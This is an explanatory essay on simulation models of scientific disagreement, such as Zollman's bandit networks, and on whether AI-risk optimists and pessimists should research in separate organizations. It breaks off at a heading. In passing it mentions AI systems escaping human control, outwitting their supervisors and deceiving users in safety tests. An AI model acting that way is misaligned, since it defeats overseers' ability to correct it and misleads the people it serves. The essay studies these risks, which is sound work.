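# Where AI Risk Breaks the Assumptions of Epistemic Diversity Models

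## What do the models of scientific diversity assume and recommend?

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. People who work on AI disagree widely about how much harm to expect. Optimists expect ordinary engineering care to keep advanced systems under control, while pessimists think that building them could end in a catastrophe from which humanity does not recover. People in the field informally call the probability of such a catastrophe P(doom). Some of the disagreement follows occupation. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey, found that AI safety researchers tended to answer differently from academics and engineers. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people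 across most intellectual work, is too far away to be worth worrying about.

In computer simulations from the philosophy of science, research groups whose members disagree for a while often do better than groups that agree at once, and sometimes they do better when their members talk to each other less. These results might support separation as a way to improve AI safety. Separation means keeping people with different views of AI risk in different organizations that share little evidence or judgment, rather than having them argue inside one. For example, optimists might work at a company that builds frontier systems (those at or near the highest capability of their time), and pessimists at an institute whose staff would rather nobody built them. This seems wasteful, since each side misses much of what the other learns. Whether the simulations justify it depends on how they work.

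### The division of cognitive labor

The underlying problem predates the simulations. If all scientists respond to the same evidence in the same way, they will all work on whichever theory looks best and nobody will work on the runner-up, even when the two are almost level. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher 1990) illustrates this with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. *Research Motivations and "The Division of Cognitive Labor"* quotes the example, in which the evidence favors phlogiston over Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when one experiment reverses the figures. Every rational chemist then switches theories as soon as the news arrives. A community that wanted to insure against choosing the wrong theory would have kept some chemists working on each.

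Kitcher's solution relied on scientists' ambition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), he and Michael Strevens, who took up the problem in 2003, argued that scientists who want credit for discoveries will divide themselves sensibly among theories if they weigh both a theory's chance of success and the number of people already working on it. In a simplified case, one theory has a 60% chance of success and its rival 30%, and those who backed the winner share the credit equally. A newcomer does better on the rival whenever its expected credit per person is larger, so the community settles when the favorite has twice as many people as the rival. Strevens added that the priority rule, which gives credit only to the first to make a discovery, creates an incentive with the same effect.

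Some of these scientists work on theories they think are probably wrong because they want the prize. In the later models, scientists divide their labor even though each one always works on the theory they believe.

### How the bandit model works

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). It is a bandit model, named after the "one-armed bandit" or slot machine, in which agents repeatedly choose among options, or arms, with unknown success rates and learn from the results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) gives the clearest account of the rules.

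1. There are two arms. Arm A succeeds with probability 0.5, and everybody knows this. Arm B succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small number, and nobody knows which. Zollman used 0.501 and 0.499.
2. Each agent starts with a random credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that B is the better arm.
3. In each round, an agent whose credence is above 0.5 pulls B a fixed number of times. An agent whose credence is below 0.5 pulls A instead. Every pull yields a payoff of 1 or 0.
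4. Each agent then looks at her own payoffs and at those of her neighbors, the agents with whom she has a link in the communication network. She updates her credence by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

For example, doctors may have an old drug with a well-known record and a new drug that could be slightly better or slightly worse.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The agent multiplies her odds by how much more probable the results are if B is the better arm than if it is the worse one. For pulls of B the rule comes to

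new odds = old odds × ((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(successes − failures).

Pulls of B change the odds only through the number of successes minus the number of failures. Pulls of A don't change the odds, because A's success rate is the same whatever the truth about B is.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.52, or odds of 1.083. She pulls B 1,000 times and gets 480 successes and 520 failures. With Zollman's rates the fraction is 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004, and raising it to the power of −40 gives 0.852. Multiplying her odds by this lowers them to 0.923 and her credence to 0.48, so in the next round she pulls A. Yet a result this poor or worse occurs about one time in ten even when B is the better arm. In the short run, changes in her credence mostly reflect chance. When B is better, an average round of 1,000 pulls raises the odds by less than 1%, while chance typically shifts them by roughly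 an eighth in either direction.

### How a group loses the better arm

One agent's bad luck does little harm as long as others keep pulling B, but it does damage when everybody updates on the same unlucky results. In Zollman's example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment or a new one that is in fact better. Two of them think the new treatment is probably better and try it. Both get mildly disappointing results, each of which had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. All four then share what they have found, and each disappointing result multiplies everybody's odds that the new treatment is better by two thirds.

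| Credence that the new treatment is better | Treatment pursued at first | Credence after both results |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | old | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | old | 0.30 |
| 0.51 | new | 0.32 |
| 0.66 | new | 0.46 |

Nobody is above 0.5 now, so all four return to the old treatment. Their work on it provides no evidence about the new one, so they will never change their minds. The chance of this is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning.

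If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again. If the treatment is better, the next trial will encourage her six times in ten, and one encouraging result would bring her credence back to 0.66. The question would have stayed open because she did not know about a colleague's failure.

Zollman then simulated the bandit model 10,000 times for each network. He made B the better arm, drew the starting credences at random, and stopped a run once every agent had switched to A or every agent had a credence in B above 0.9999. Groups settled on B most often in a cycle, where each agent sees only her two neighbors, and least often in a complete network, where everyone sees everyone. When complete networks did settle on B, however, they did so much faster than cycles. The wheel, a cycle with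 one agent at the center whom everyone sees, fell between the two in both reliability and speed.

Bala and Goyal had already found a weakness like the wheel's in infinite populations. Agents on an endless line, each seeing only their two immediate neighbors, are certain to reach the truth under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. Adding a "royal family" of a few agents whom everyone can see removes that certainty, because one run of bad luck in the family misleads the whole population. Zollman went through every possible network of up to six agents and found that the density of links predicted failure, but unequal connections like the royal family's did not. After disappointing results from B, four times as many agents changed arms in a highly connected six-agent group as in a sparse one. If only one agent was still pulling B, the connected group was almost three times as likely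 to have nobody pulling it in the next round.

Philosophers now call this advantage of sparse groups the Zollman effect, though Rosenstock and colleagues found it only when the learning problem is hard. Sparse groups are less likely to make the only lasting error these agents can make, which is to give up on B too early. When A is the better arm, the group always ends up with A, because anyone still pulling B keeps collecting evidence against it.

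### The ulcer case

The standard historical example is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper gut. In the first half of the twentieth century, doctors considered two explanations, excess acid and bacteria. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer examined stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor 2022) recounts that the study persuaded the research community that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and the field settled on acid. A few doctors went on treating ulcers with antibiotics, but hardly anyone noticed. The consensus held until the 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, was the main cause. They received the Nobel Prize for this work in 2005.

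In the model's terms, research on bacteria was arm B, Palmer's study was a bad batch of results that everyone saw, and nearly everyone pulled arm A for about 25 years. Wu and O'Connor suggest that if the study had been less influential, researchers who did not know about it might have kept looking for bacteria and confirmed the right theory sooner.

Palmer's case fits the model imperfectly, because his error did not come from the kind of bad luck that misleads the model's agents. He used a stain that shows the bacterium poorly, so a hundred repetitions of his study would have given the same wrong answer, whereas a hundred more pulls of arm B would tend to correct a bad start. Medicine needed somebody to use a different stain. The case is therefore evidence for variety of method as much as for slow communication, and a community can communicate slowly and still have very little variety of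 method.

### Searching for peaks

A second family of models replaces the two arms with a landscape. Each point represents an approach to a research problem, its height represents how good that approach is, and agents search for high points. An agent who keeps moving uphill will reach the top of a smooth landscape with a single hill, but if there are several hills, the agent can get stuck on top of a low one, where every step leads down.

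*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon 2009) presents the version best known in philosophy, a grid with two peaks. Some agents ignore what others have done. Followers move to nearby spots that others have already explored and found good, while mavericks avoid those spots and look for unexplored ones. Mixed groups did well because the followers could follow up on the mavericks' discoveries.

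Another version, the NK landscape, lets the modeler set how rugged the landscape is. An approach is a string of N yes-or-no choices, and K sets how many of the choices depend on each other. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reports that densely connected teams do best on simple problems, where K is near zero, and that sparsely connected teams do better on complex ones. A densely connected team hears of the first decent solution and converges on it, so better ones go untried. Unlike in the bandit model, nobody has wrongly rejected a better approach, but the remedy is much the same.

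### The recommendations

The most quoted advice is to limit communication. Zollman prefers groups with limited information when getting the right answer matters more than getting it soon, provided that the network stays connected. If it splits in two, favorable results about B in one part can never reach the other. Four of his five most reliable six-agent networks had the fewest links that could keep all six agents connected.

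Stubbornness can have the same effect. In 2010 Zollman gave his agents richer beliefs, in which an arm's success rate can be anything between 0 and 1 and the first estimate counts as much as a certain number of imaginary earlier pulls. Suppose an agent's first estimate for B is 0.5 and she then sees 400 successes in 1,000 pulls. If the first estimate has the weight of 4 pulls, her new estimate is 402/1,004, or about 0.40. If it has the weight of 4,000 pulls, her new estimate is 2,400/5,000, or 0.48. If her estimate for A is 0.45, she drops B in the first case and keeps testing it in the second.

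Modelers have since found many such mechanisms. Wu and O'Connor's survey includes mild confirmation bias, moderate distrust between subgroups and secretive industrial research. Smaldino and colleagues add noisy communication and occasional rather than constant contact. They argue that all of these work by prolonging what Zollman called transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for every option to be tested properly and then gives way to agreement. In their view, any mechanism that does this will improve the group's final solution but make the group take longer to reach it.

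Experiments with people partly support this. Zollman's review, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several in which limiting information sometimes helped groups with landscape-like problems. Wu and O'Connor describe one in which teams of six built up inventions step by step, and the teams whose members all saw each other's work failed to reach the most advanced inventions. They also cite an experiment in which poorly connected groups were generally at a disadvantage.

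The diversity these models recommend is transient, and its being transient matters as much as the diversity itself. In the 2010 model, groups of very stubborn agents did best when every agent could see all the evidence, because only a large amount of it could change their minds. Groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected often had not agreed after 10,000 rounds. Stubbornness and limited communication can each help alone, but together they can leave a community stuck in its starting positions.

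### From the models to separate organizations

People's views about AI risk guide their research much as agents' credences guide their pulls in the models. Someone who thinks a danger is imaginary will not spend years looking for it, and someone who thinks a safety technique is hopeless will not try it. If the whole field agreed early on either view, it would stop gathering evidence about the other, as agents in the models stop gathering evidence about B. The question also seems hard in the sense that matters for the Zollman effect, because the evidence is noisy and arrives in small amounts. If optimists and pessimists worked in the same organization, a striking early result or one admired colleague could lead them all to the same view. In separate organizations, each group keeps testing its own approach. The pessimists look for ways in which systems fail, the optimists find out which of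 the feared problems engineering can solve, and each group gathers evidence that the other would not have collected. Nobody has to feign a belief or work on something they think is pointless. This is a good argument for separation, and the best one the models offer.

Some people in and around AI safety have called for more intellectual diversity for related reasons. They complain that newcomers must accept a common set of premises before anyone listens to them, most of it from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, both of whom warn of catastrophe. They argue that people who all learned the subject from the same few authors are likely to make the same mistakes, and that the field is too young and has too few testable facts to justify such deference to its premises. Others answer that many active researchers know these writings well and accept only parts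 of them. The critics want a wider range of people in one conversation, whereas the case for giving each view a separate conversation depends on the further argument from the models.

Even on the models' terms, that further argument has a weakness. An organization founded around a view of AI risk, and that hires people who share it, is likely to be both stubborn and isolated, and that combination kept Zollman's groups from ever agreeing. Wu and O'Connor report a similar limit for distrust between two subgroups: moderate distrust improves the group's learning, but very high distrust harms it. In another model they describe, a small group of industrial scientists reads everybody's research and shares none of its own. The rest of the community has less evidence, so it spends longer on unpromising options, and the secretive group learns from the results. This does create diversity, but only the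 industrial scientists benefit from it. Wu and O'Connor favor requiring industry to share its research, which for AI would mean less separation.

No published simulation appears to have modeled beliefs about AI risk directly, but the closest work addresses related questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a bandit model of how to regulate dual-use research, which can serve harmful as well as useful ends. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) applies the diversity argument to AI systems and recommends communities of differently built models over a single very capable one, because one model may not get stuck where another does.

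The most suggestive recent model is about chemistry. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) gave sixteen simulated agents two theories of combustion, phlogiston and oxygen, which make different predictions about whether a burned solid loses or gains mass. The oxygen theory was correct in the simulation. Half the agents observed mass and half observed the uptake of gas. When agents told each other only what each theory would predict, the gas observers came to favor phlogiston and the mass observers oxygen, and they stayed that way. When agents also told each other how strongly they favored each theory, both halves settled on oxygen. Similarly, an AI company might mostly see its products working, while an institute mostly sees laboratory tests in which they fail. Exchanging technical predictions might not lead the two to agree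 unless they also exchanged overall judgments, and under separation they would share little of either.

### What the argument takes for granted

Because there is no direct simulation, the case for separation rests on an analogy, which is only as good as the match between the models' assumptions and the facts about AI. Five assumptions matter most: agents see their payoffs, they can repeat a trial, they have plenty of time, an error harms only the agent who makes it, and the truth does not depend on what anyone believes.

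Zollman listed the first assumption as one of his own and judged it of little concern, since payoffs in science stand for experimental results. Smaldino and colleagues find a version of it across the whole family of models, in which agents can compare solutions directly and agree on how good each one is. AI optimists and pessimists, however, disagree about a catastrophe that nobody has observed. Both sides have only proxy evidence: test results, minor incidents and other observations that bear on a catastrophe without being one.

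*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) suggests that the difference between a theory's apparent and actual quality could be serious. It simulates communities of agents who sample an artificial world, fit small neural networks to their data as theories, and copy parts of each other's theories. The agents can judge a theory only by how well it fits the data they have, but the modelers can also check it against the world itself. Across 2,301 simulations, the agents consistently overrated their own theories. They overrated them more when they preferred to copy the theories that looked most successful, and more still in more complex worlds. Communities with this preference weeded out poor theories well but were bad at finding better ones. When agents changed their copying habits to look as successful as possible, their theories got worse.

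The second assumption is that another round always follows. An agent in the bandit model who pulls a bad arm loses one round's payoff and can choose again, so no pull of B can end the trials. Pessimists about AI fear that a sufficiently capable system that escapes human control could bring ruin, after which no further trials would be possible.

Agents in these models have as much time as they need. Successful six-agent groups in Zollman's simulations took, on average, from a few hundred rounds to more than a thousand, depending on the network, and the most reliable networks were generally slow. A real decision has a horizon, a number of rounds after which nobody can change it. If the horizon is 50 rounds, a group that would have reached the right answer in round 900 is too late.

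The bandit model also assumes that an agent who pulls the worse arm bears the whole loss, while her neighbors lose nothing and still see her results. Because exploration benefits others in this way, too little of it is a concern in some of the models. A company that releases a dangerous AI system, however, spreads the loss over people who never agreed to the trial and may have argued against it. Smaldino and colleagues give a related condition, that team members share goals and willingly pass on information, and they count poorly aligned incentives among the main exceptions to their principle. Competing AI companies do not obviously meet this condition.

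Finally, the modeler fixes B's success rate before the first round, and the agents' beliefs don't change it. Similarly, the cause of ulcers stayed the same during the decades when nearly every doctor was wrong about it. But beliefs about an AI catastrophe can change its probability, because people may take more precautions if they expect one and fewer if they don't.

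## When does keeping researchers apart help in the models?

Zollman's simulated researchers had a very hard problem, choosing between two arms with success rates of 50.1% and 50%. He reported that the cycle did better than the complete network whatever the settings. Rosenstock and colleagues tested this over a much wider range, with success rates for the better arm from 50.1% to 70%, from 1 to 6,000 pulls a round, and groups of 4 to 100 agents. They ran at least 10,000 simulations of each network for each setting. Over most of the range, a complete network found the better arm as often as a cycle did.

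### How hard the problem has to be

With ten agents and 1,000 pulls a round, the cycle's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and zero when B succeeded 52.5% of the time or more.

Some arithmetic shows why the benefit of keeping researchers apart disappears so quickly. In a group of ten with random starting credences, about five agents will begin by pulling B. Even if B is the better arm, their results may contain more failures than successes, which would count as evidence against it. This becomes less likely as B's advantage grows.

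| B's success rate | Chance that one agent's 1,000 pulls count against B | Chance that five agents' 5,000 pulls count against B | Advantage of the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 46% | 44% | largest |
| 51% | 25% | 8% | under 2 points |
| 52.5% | 5% | 0.02% | none |

In the bottom row, the combined results of five agents almost never mislead. A group that shares everything at once is therefore unlikely to give up on B, and a sparse network adds little protection against doing so. In the top row, five agents' combined results mislead almost as often as one agent's. Sharing them hardly improves the evidence in any one round, and when the evidence is misleading, it misleads everyone at once.

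Small batches of data have the same effect as small differences between the arms. If B succeeds 51% of the time and each agent pulls it only 10 times a round, five agents' combined results count against it 39% of the time instead of 8%. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the cycle's advantage grew as batches shrank. They note that agents need about the same total data to settle a question whatever the batch size. But agents with small batches update more often, and each update is another chance to abandon B after a short unlucky run.

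Small groups also benefit more from sparse connections. With Zollman's original success rates, groups of 100 found the better arm in 99.12% of runs on the complete network and in every run on the cycle, but took about a hundred times as long on the cycle.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the cycle in these simulations, so limiting communication did not reduce accuracy, at least when the agents had unlimited time. They still found the advice to limit communication odd, since it means sharing less data exactly when good data are hardest to get. They prefer remedies that let everybody see all the evidence. For example, a field can require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory, which prevents researchers from acting on short unlucky runs. It can also have some researchers keep investigating both theories when one looks worse.

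### Researchers who keep exploring

In a model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), eight agents usually choose the arm with the better average so far, but try the other with a fixed probability. The worse arm always yields 0. The better arm yields 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 9, so about 46% of its pulls yield less than 0.

Agents in a cycle earned more on average than agents in a complete network when they explored little, but less when they explored a lot. Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model and found that the cycle did better when agents explored 5% of the time and the complete network did better at 35%. Agents who explore that often keep producing evidence about both arms, whatever they have heard from others, so extra links can spread information without stopping agents from gathering more. Here too, both advantages shrank when the better arm was easier to recognize.

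This result most clearly reverses the advice to communicate less, but it requires a lot of exploration. At an exploration rate of 35%, agents spend more than a third of their rounds on an arm they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman argue that scientists left to themselves will explore too little, and that encouraging unpopular, risky research can improve results. Zollman describes exploration as a public good because the explorer accepts a worse expected result and the whole group gets the evidence.

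Another danger of close contact is that people adopt each other's opinions, but much less exploration may be enough to remove it. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues simulated groups of 3 to 12 agents who all saw each other's data. In some groups the agents also averaged their estimates of each arm after every round, while in others they ignored one another's opinions. When agents always tested the arm they favored, the averaging groups found the better arm significantly less often. After averaging, they all agreed, so they all tested the same arm and learned nothing about the other.

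The difference disappeared when each agent tried the other arm in one round out of 200. At that rate, ten agents who had all settled on the wrong arm would still make about 500 batches of 1,000 pulls on the right one over a simulation's 10,000 rounds. Reluctance to switch helped less. When agents waited ten rounds before leaving an arm that had fallen behind, those who ignored opinions still did better. When they waited fifty rounds, groups of ten succeeded 95.7% of the time if they ignored opinions and 93.1% if they averaged them.

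Less eager copying can also replace separation. When 100 agents search a rugged landscape and regularly copy the best solution among their neighbors, they improve quickly but often get stuck on a mediocre peak, and more links make this worse. If each agent instead copies a randomly chosen neighbor with a better solution, the group improves more slowly but ends up higher, and it stays accurate as links are added. This rule is less dependable when agents copy each other every round, because they have no time to improve what they have copied. Agents also have an incentive not to follow it. In a mixed group, those who always copy the best solution do better early on and finish with the same solution as everyone else, so they benefit from the others' slower search without being slowed themselves.

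### When disagreement becomes permanent

Each of these remedies prolongs disagreement, and a community that combines several of them can disagree for too long. Zollman's simulations of groups of seven stubborn agents show how the effects add up. He drew the numbers of imaginary successes and failures behind each agent's first estimate at random, up to a maximum. With a maximum of 4, the cycle was the most reliable network. Around 3,000, the cycle, the wheel and the complete network were about equally reliable. Above that, more and more runs in the sparse networks ended without agreement, and the complete network was the most reliable.

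Suppose an agent believes the better arm succeeds 40% of the time, when it really succeeds 50% of the time, and she knows the other arm succeeds 49.9% of the time. If her belief has the weight of 4 earlier pulls, then with average luck fewer than 400 pulls of the better arm will change her mind, which is less than one batch of 1,000. If it has the weight of 7,000, she needs about 693,000 pulls. In a complete network where six colleagues each pull that arm 1,000 times a round, she will see that many in 116 rounds. In a cycle where only one of her neighbors pulls it, she will need 693 rounds. If neither neighbor pulls it, she sees no evidence about it until one of them changes their mind.

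People who want the same outcome can still end up divided. Brocas and Carrillo (2025), in *Local Signals, Global Stakes*, ran a laboratory experiment in which groups with shared goals received noisy information and passed it on only locally. Groups agreed on the correct action less often in larger networks with fewer local connections and unevenly distributed information, and wrong beliefs persisted in small pockets. In bandit models, a community can also stay divided when its members distrust evidence from people who disagree with them.

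### Experiments with people

Experiments on whether sparse groups solve problems better have given conflicting results. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people search for high payoffs, and according to Rosenstock and colleagues, the less connected groups seemed to do better on the harder searches. Mason and Watts (2012) compared eight networks on another search task and found that those that spread information faster did better. Zollman's review lists the Mason and Watts experiment among those in which limiting information sometimes helped, but other researchers cite it as evidence for the opposite.

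One explanation comes from the experiment with six-person teams that Wu and O'Connor describe. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) asked people to combine ingredients three at a time to make a virtual remedy for a virus. Each person had 72 trials. Certain mixtures unlocked a new ingredient on one of two paths, A or B, and each new ingredient allowed further discoveries on that path. After three discoveries on each path, a group could combine the paths and go further than either allowed alone.

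Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports 144 participants, which makes 24 groups of six. In half the groups, all members saw each other's remedies after every trial. Each of the other groups was split into three pairs. Members of a pair saw each other's work, and from trial 36 onward people occasionally visited another pair.

| Result by the end | Fully connected groups | Groups of three pairs |
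|---|---|---|
| Third discovery on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third discovery on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

The fully connected groups did better at first. They quickly adopted whatever scored well, reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average, and then stopped improving. The pairs often took different paths and exchanged discoveries once visits began. Five of the paired groups still failed. In three of them, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but a visit led the weaker pairs to abandon theirs too soon.

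Derex and Boyd argue that Mason and Watts's task lacked this kind of dependence on earlier steps. People could move between any two points on its map, so a group stuck on a low peak could escape with one lucky jump. In the remedy task, people could not reach an advanced ingredient until someone had found the ones before it, and starting on the other path meant accepting a lower score. Separation may therefore matter most where progress is cumulative and changing direction makes results worse at first. But copying was unusually easy in the remedy experiment, and Derex and Boyd warn that small isolated groups in real life can lose skills and will innovate more slowly.

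The results also depend on how people copy each other. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* simulated ten networks and reproduced both kinds of result by changing how agents learned from each other. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members follow the most common solution, while less connected ones do better when members copy whoever has the best solution.

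Separation helped in a test closer to professional research. *Impact of network structure on collective learning* used a data science competition modeled on contests such as the Netflix Prize. In every trial, groups in which information spread less efficiently found significantly better solutions. But a group may get the same benefit by waiting before its members copy each other. In the simulations in *Copy or collaborate?*, groups worked for ten rounds. When they spent at least the first round collaborating rather than copying, a fully connected group had better best and average solutions than a group arranged in a line.

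### AI safety as a hard problem

AI safety seems to be one of the hard problems for which separation helps, because its evidence is noisy and scarce. The difficulty of a bandit problem depends on how strongly each result favors one hypothesis over the other. Optimists and pessimists make very different predictions, but a system that passes a safety test may have been almost as likely to pass if the pessimists are right. Few organizations produce such results, too. If each organization acts like one agent with its own favored approach, the community is closer in size to Zollman's groups of six or ten than to a group of 100.

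Rosenstock and colleagues think that nobody has a good sense of which real communities match which models, and that we should be less confident that the Zollman effect is common in real communities because it appears under only a narrow range of conditions in the models. They also cite simulations by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents try to sway the community toward their own view, and connected networks did better. Companies that sell AI systems have an interest in persuading people that their products are safe, and a regulator or researcher who hears mostly from one of them would be like a poorly connected agent in those simulations.

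The value of separation also depends on what AI researchers would do if they worked together. If some of them would keep testing an approach that they or their colleagues thought less likely to succeed, perhaps because an organization paid for the work or a funder required it, most of the reason for keeping them apart would disappear. Separation offers more protection if everyone would instead follow the prevailing opinion. It may also help less where people already work in different ways. In Huang's *Landscapes and Bandits*, simulated agents search a landscape with unreliable measurements and recheck any result from someone they distrust. This distrust helped most in groups whose members searched in similar ways and added little where their methods already differed. Pessimists who study how AI models deceive and optimists who build safeguards may already differ enough to make some of the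 separation unnecessary.

The remedy experiment suggests one advantage of sorting people by belief when they work apart. Three of the paired groups failed because all their pairs happened to choose the same path, which optimists and pessimists are less likely to do. But the successful groups needed visits to combine their findings, and each visitor could tell from the scores which remedies worked. Organizations that disagree about AI risk would need both contact and an equally clear way to judge each other's results.

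## What can be learned about a catastrophe that has not happened?

Agents in the bandit model see the result of every pull, but nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so people must estimate how likely one is from its absence and from lesser events. Each time a company releases a frontier system and no catastrophe follows, that is some evidence for the optimists, though how much depends on what each side expected.

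### Counting quiet releases

Suppose, purely for illustration, that optimists put the chance of catastrophe at 1% per frontier release and pessimists put it at 10%. A quiet release then has a probability of 0.99 if the optimists are right and 0.90 if the pessimists are right, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of the optimists by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Someone who starts undecided, at odds of 1 to 1, reaches odds of 10 to 1 after n quiet releases, where

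1.1^n ≥ 10, so n ≥ ln 10 / ln 1.1 ≈ 24.2.

She needs 25 of them. If both sides think the danger is a tenth as large, she needs about ten times as many, even though the pessimists' estimate is still ten times the optimists'.

| Optimists' chance per release | Pessimists' chance per release | Factor per quiet release | Quiet releases needed for 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.1 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.009 | 255 |
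| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0009 | 2,558 |

At ten frontier releases a year, these would take about two and a half years, 25 years and 250 years. A catastrophe would immediately multiply the odds by ten in the pessimists' favor, but it might leave no survivors to use that evidence. If the pessimists in the top row are right, the chance of getting through 25 releases safely is only 7%. The bandit model leaves out this danger of learning by trial.

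The calculation also treats each release as an independent trial. Successive models from one company share much of their design and many of their safeguards, so ten of them may provide little more evidence than one.

### Danger that starts later

Some pessimists expect little danger until AI systems pass a level of capability that none has reached, such as the ability to outwit the people who supervise them. Until then, these pessimists predict the same releases without a catastrophe as the optimists do, so no number of such releases should change the odds between the two views.

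Someone who takes both kinds of pessimism seriously will learn a little from quiet releases and then stop learning. Suppose she gives 50% credence to the optimists' view, 25% to the view that each release already carries a 10% danger, and 25% to the view that the danger stays at the optimists' 1% until systems pass the threshold. After 25 quiet releases before the threshold, these credences become 65%, 3% and 32%. Her total credence in pessimism has fallen from 50% to 35%, almost all of it in the threshold view, and further quiet releases before the threshold can't bring it below one third.

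Optimists can fairly object that pessimists could protect this view forever by raising the threshold whenever a more capable system turns out to be harmless. The objection doesn't apply to pessimists who name the threshold in advance, because each harmless release above it then counts as evidence against their pessimism.

### What a clean record rules out

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of the event never occurring in n trials. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

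Thirty quiet releases would therefore just about rule out a danger of 10% per release. Ruling out 1% would take 300, and 0.1% would take 3,000. This is a stricter test than the odds calculation, which compared only two possible rates. After 25 quiet releases, 1% is about ten times better supported than 10%, but a danger of 5% would still produce such a record more than a quarter of the time. If the outcome is human extinction, even 0.1% per release may be far too high, and no realistic number of releases could show that the danger is lower. The rule also assumes that the next release is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each new system is more capable than the last.

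### Records that only survivors can read

Another worry is that a catastrophe could leave nobody to read the record of it. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that people underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would have prevented human observers from existing. ("Anthropic" here refers to the conditions for human observers, not the AI company.) They were writing about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

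Suppose that half of 1,000 Earth-like planets suffer a huge impact, and that intelligent life emerges on only one in ten of those but on all the others. There are then observers on 50 damaged planets and 500 untouched ones. Only 50 of these 550 planets, or 9%, have an impact in their history, although the true rate was 50%. The deadlier the catastrophe, the more the survivors' records understate its frequency. If it always kills everyone, no observers will find one in their planet's past, whatever the true rate.

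The same argument seems to apply to AI. If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, anyone able to count releases will find only quiet ones, whichever side is right. On this reasoning, the factor for a quiet release is 1, and we would learn nothing even from the 25 releases in the first example.

The usual reply is that survival is evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and survives because every marksman misses. She could not have observed her own death, but her survival still needs explaining, because it was much more likely if the marksmen meant to miss.

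In the planet example, the disagreement is over which probabilities to compare. A planet has a 50% chance of escaping an impact if the impact rate is 50%, and a 95% chance if the rate is 5%, so a clean history multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by 1.9. Observers who take their own existence for granted instead compare the share of observers who see a clean history, which is 91% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower one. For them, a clean history multiplies the odds by only 1.09.

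Taking existence for granted is at least arguable for ancient impacts, because nobody had an opinion about them before they could have happened. It is hard to defend for AI, because the people who now estimate the risk were alive before the first frontier release and could have formed a view then. Their survival gives them new information, as it does for Leslie's prisoner, so the factor of 1.1 still applies. This kind of selection also hides only catastrophes that leave no observers, and an accident that killed a thousand people would leave many.

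### Proxy evidence

Proxy evidence about AI comes mainly from evaluations, interpretability research and incidents. Evaluations test what a system can do or tends to do. Interpretability researchers examine a system's internal activity for signs of how it reaches its answers. Incidents are cases where a system causes unplanned harm or nearly does. All three provide results much sooner than catastrophes do, and they might settle the dispute if both sides agreed on what the results meant.

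Agents in the bandit model always agree on how much a result should change their odds, because they all know B's two possible success rates. With AI risk, nobody knows how probable a given test result is in a world that is heading for catastrophe. Suppose a test shows that a system deceives its users. A pessimist might give this result a 90% chance if the danger is great and a 30% chance if it is small, so it would triple her odds that the danger is great. An optimist might think that immature systems nearly always misbehave somehow and that engineers then fix them. He gives the result a 90% chance either way, so his odds don't change. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and more results of this kind will widen their disagreement.

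METR (2025), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, described a narrower version of this problem. Researchers were getting better at measuring how well AI systems do AI research, but they still disagreed about what the measurements implied. Some expected that if AI automated this work, the resulting acceleration would transform the economy, while others were skeptical. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, therefore ran a pilot survey to find out where experts disagreed most. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) what they would expect to follow from several hypothetical results.

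### The test incidents of 2026

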